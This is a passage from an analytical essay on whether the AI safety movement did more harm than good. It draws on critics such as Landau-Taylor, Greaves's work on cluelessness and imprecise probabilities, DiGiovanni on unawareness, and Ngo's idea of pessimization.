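Landau-Taylor's reason for doubting the value of a delay is also incomplete. He considers whether governments will improve but says little about whether alignment research will. Researchers usually keep what they have learned, so a delay might help even a country whose government is getting worse. The omission is odd because he accepts that the philosophical arguments for danger justify technical research.

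Landau-Taylor also disagrees with the distraction argument. He says that groups worried about misinformation and biased algorithms kept taking over the movement's name and borrowing its intellectual authority. If he is right, talk of extinction helped these groups, whereas Gebru and Bender say it drew attention away from their concerns. He considers that help harmful because he thinks these groups want to censor chatbots, but they would consider it a benefit.

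A critic could argue that the movement did harm whether or not AI is dangerous. If catastrophe is a real danger, the critic can say that the movement made it worse by starting a race. If the danger is imaginary, the critic can say that the movement wasted lawmakers' time. These claims are consistent because the distraction argument doesn't depend on whether the movement sped AI up or slowed it down. The race and delay arguments can't be combined this way, because the movement's effect on the pace of AI is the same whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous.

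### Greaves on cluelessness

Even a critic who avoids these mistakes has to decide how likely it is that the movement did more harm than good. Philosophers call the worry that nobody can answer such questions "cluelessness". Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) begins with someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the road. Helping her holds up other people for a few seconds on their way home, and eventually changes which child some couple conceives. Everything that child and its descendants do is then an effect of the decision.

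These effects don't fade, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If each is equally likely to be one unit of good or one unit of harm, the typical imbalance grows with the square root of their number. A hundred effects leave a net good or harm of about 8 units, and 10,000 leave about 80. So nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping the old lady will make the world better.

Greaves thinks this should not stop anyone from helping. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which refusing to help does. Both stories should get the same probability, so they cancel out in the expected value and leave only the foreseeable effects.

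This reply relies on the rule that possibilities are equally likely when nothing favours one over another. Applied carelessly, the rule gives contradictory answers. A book of unknown colour has a 50% chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if each colour is a separate option. Greaves answers that some restricted version of the rule must be right, because medical statistics depend on something like it.

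She thinks the problem is more serious in cases that meet three conditions:

1. There are reasons to think that the long-run effects of one choice would tend to be much better.
2. There are also reasons to think that the long-run effects of the alternative would tend to be much better.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can cancel them out as they can the stories about the dictator.

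The AI safety movement meets all three conditions. It trained people to make AI safer, it also helped found companies that raced to build AI, and there is no agreed way to weigh these effects against each other.

### A range instead of a number

Greaves considers the idea that people in this position should keep a set of probabilities, containing every one that the evidence doesn't rule out in favour of another. For timing, the chance that the movement sped AI up might range from 50% to 80%, and the chance that faster is worse from 40% to 80%. If the two are independent, the chance of harm ranges from 44% to 68%. Because that range extends both below and above 50%, it doesn't show whether harm is more likely than benefit.

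Suppose a donor is deciding whether to give to a safety charity, and some probabilities in the set favour giving while others favour keeping the money. Greaves compares three rules. A liberal rule permits an option unless every probability in the set favours the same alternative, so the donor may do either. A restrictive rule forbids an option if even one probability favours an alternative, so the donor may do neither. A third rule leaves it indeterminate whether giving is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, since under the other two the donor could pick at random.

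She isn't sure the discomfort is justified. Going to war, raising taxes, choosing a degree and having children all meet her three conditions, and most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. She also grants that a sceptic may be right that people should just settle on their own probabilities and choose whatever looks best on average.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen goes further than Greaves. Mogensen calls the sceptic's reply naive because he thinks nobody can reasonably express such deep uncertainty as a single number. Lewis instead describes cluelessness as fragility, meaning that we can still assign a probability, but a little new evidence could change it a lot.

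Suppose two people each put a project's chance of doing good at 60%. One has seen 600 of 1,000 similar projects do good, and the other has seen 6 of 10. If each then sees five more projects do harm and recalculates the success rate, the first person's estimate falls to 59.7% and the second's to 40%. Schmied's tentative 60% for the whole movement is like the second person's estimate, because there are fewer than ten similar movements to compare it with.

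Whether the estimate is fragile or imprecise matters in practice. Someone with a fragile 60% has a reason to support the movement for now, and a strong reason to look for more evidence before doing anything irreversible. Someone whose range includes 50% has no such reason to support it, but no reason to shut it down either. Cluelessness is therefore little use to critics, because it undermines the claim that the movement did harm overall as much as the claim that it did good. It also applies to accelerationism.

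### DiGiovanni on unawareness

DiGiovanni defends a stronger form of cluelessness. People can't assign probabilities to outcomes they have never thought of, and they think of most others in crude groups such as "AI takes over", which covers many futures of very different value. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody can say which of two actions has better consequences for everyone, everywhere, over all time. In the *AMA* (2026), a forum question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni, one reader asked whether a good theory of movements that try to shape powerful technologies would change this for AI safety. DiGiovanni suspected it would not, because the web of causes would be "ludicrously complex" and skill at forecasting the next few years might not carry over to the far future, but found it hard to say without knowing what such a theory would look like.

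Part of the case for this view is a list of actions that once seemed good and later seemed harmful. DiGiovanni's best example is the advice to eat less beef. Many people who cared about animals thought this advice was clearly good, until they realised that people might replace beef with meat from smaller animals, so that many more animals would suffer. The list also includes early campaigning about the danger of AI, because it may have inspired people to build AI.

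A reader objected that people had known about both problems for years. Bostrom had coined the phrase "attention hazard" by 2011, and in 2015 someone told this reader that MIRI was net negative for that reason. On this view, the campaigners had thought of the risk but misjudged its size, an ordinary mistake that better evidence might have prevented. DiGiovanni replied that the campaigners were only coarsely aware of the danger and gave it too little weight because they didn't know the specific ways it could happen.

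Landau-Taylor's memory of 2013 supports both. The two rationalist leaders he questioned already knew the argument that their campaign might cause an arms race. But he says that people then imagined a contest with foreign projects, like the space race, and the race that came was a commercial one between American companies.

The reader also thought that the big surprises had mostly stopped. Effective altruists used to talk a lot about undiscovered considerations that could overturn their plans, and now they mostly refine what they already knew in 2016. Schmied similarly said that people had known about all the possible harms on the list for several years, though the space of possible considerations is so vast that some are probably missing. But ten years is a short time to judge by. Another reader mentioned the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for eternal life and could hardly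 have imagined modern war.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), a reply to DiGiovanni, distinguishes hard questions from unanswerable ones. Being clueless, in the philosophical sense, means holding that nobody could realistically reach any reasonable judgement, however carefully they looked. The reply argues that this conclusion is far too strong to settle in advance. When asked, even DiGiovanni guessed that people are becoming slightly less clueless, because living through such rapid progress in AI makes it easier to reason about what will shape the far future.

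Much of this dispute disappears when the question is narrower. Whether Open Philanthropy's grant helped OpenAI, or whether RLHF made ChatGPT better, is hard to answer, but no harder than many questions in economic history. The movement's effect on AI's arrival date is harder to estimate, and is better given as a range than as a single figure. Its total effect on all future generations is the least certain, and the difference between a 52% and a 60% chance of net harm means very little.

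### Ngo's refusal to give a total

Ngo declines to give an overall verdict on the movement, but he thinks people can judge one another without one. He objects to what he calls pessimization, the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. To establish this, he needs to show that people who said they would advance safety more than capabilities did the reverse. He doesn't need to show that faster AI development is worse, a premise Landau-Taylor also lacks.

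This makes Ngo's claim much easier to defend, but he still has to show what would have happened otherwise. For instance, if Christiano's defence of his own work on RLHF is right, Christiano didn't produce the opposite of what he intended.

Ngo has a reason to distrust that kind of defence. He compares it to an investor who says the market is in a bubble but promises to sell your shares before the crash. The plan could work, but it depends on predicting what many other people will do, including some with the same plan. Safety-minded staff at rival AI companies were in much the same position. Ngo therefore advises people to act as if they were choosing for a much wider group than themselves. He also wants them to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs prove false.

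Ngo's advice is easier to follow than calculating the effects on all future generations, but it still requires judgements about consequences. He says that research is robustly valuable when honest people do it in search of deep scientific understanding. That is also a prediction, and deep understanding of how AI works could also help someone build a more powerful system.
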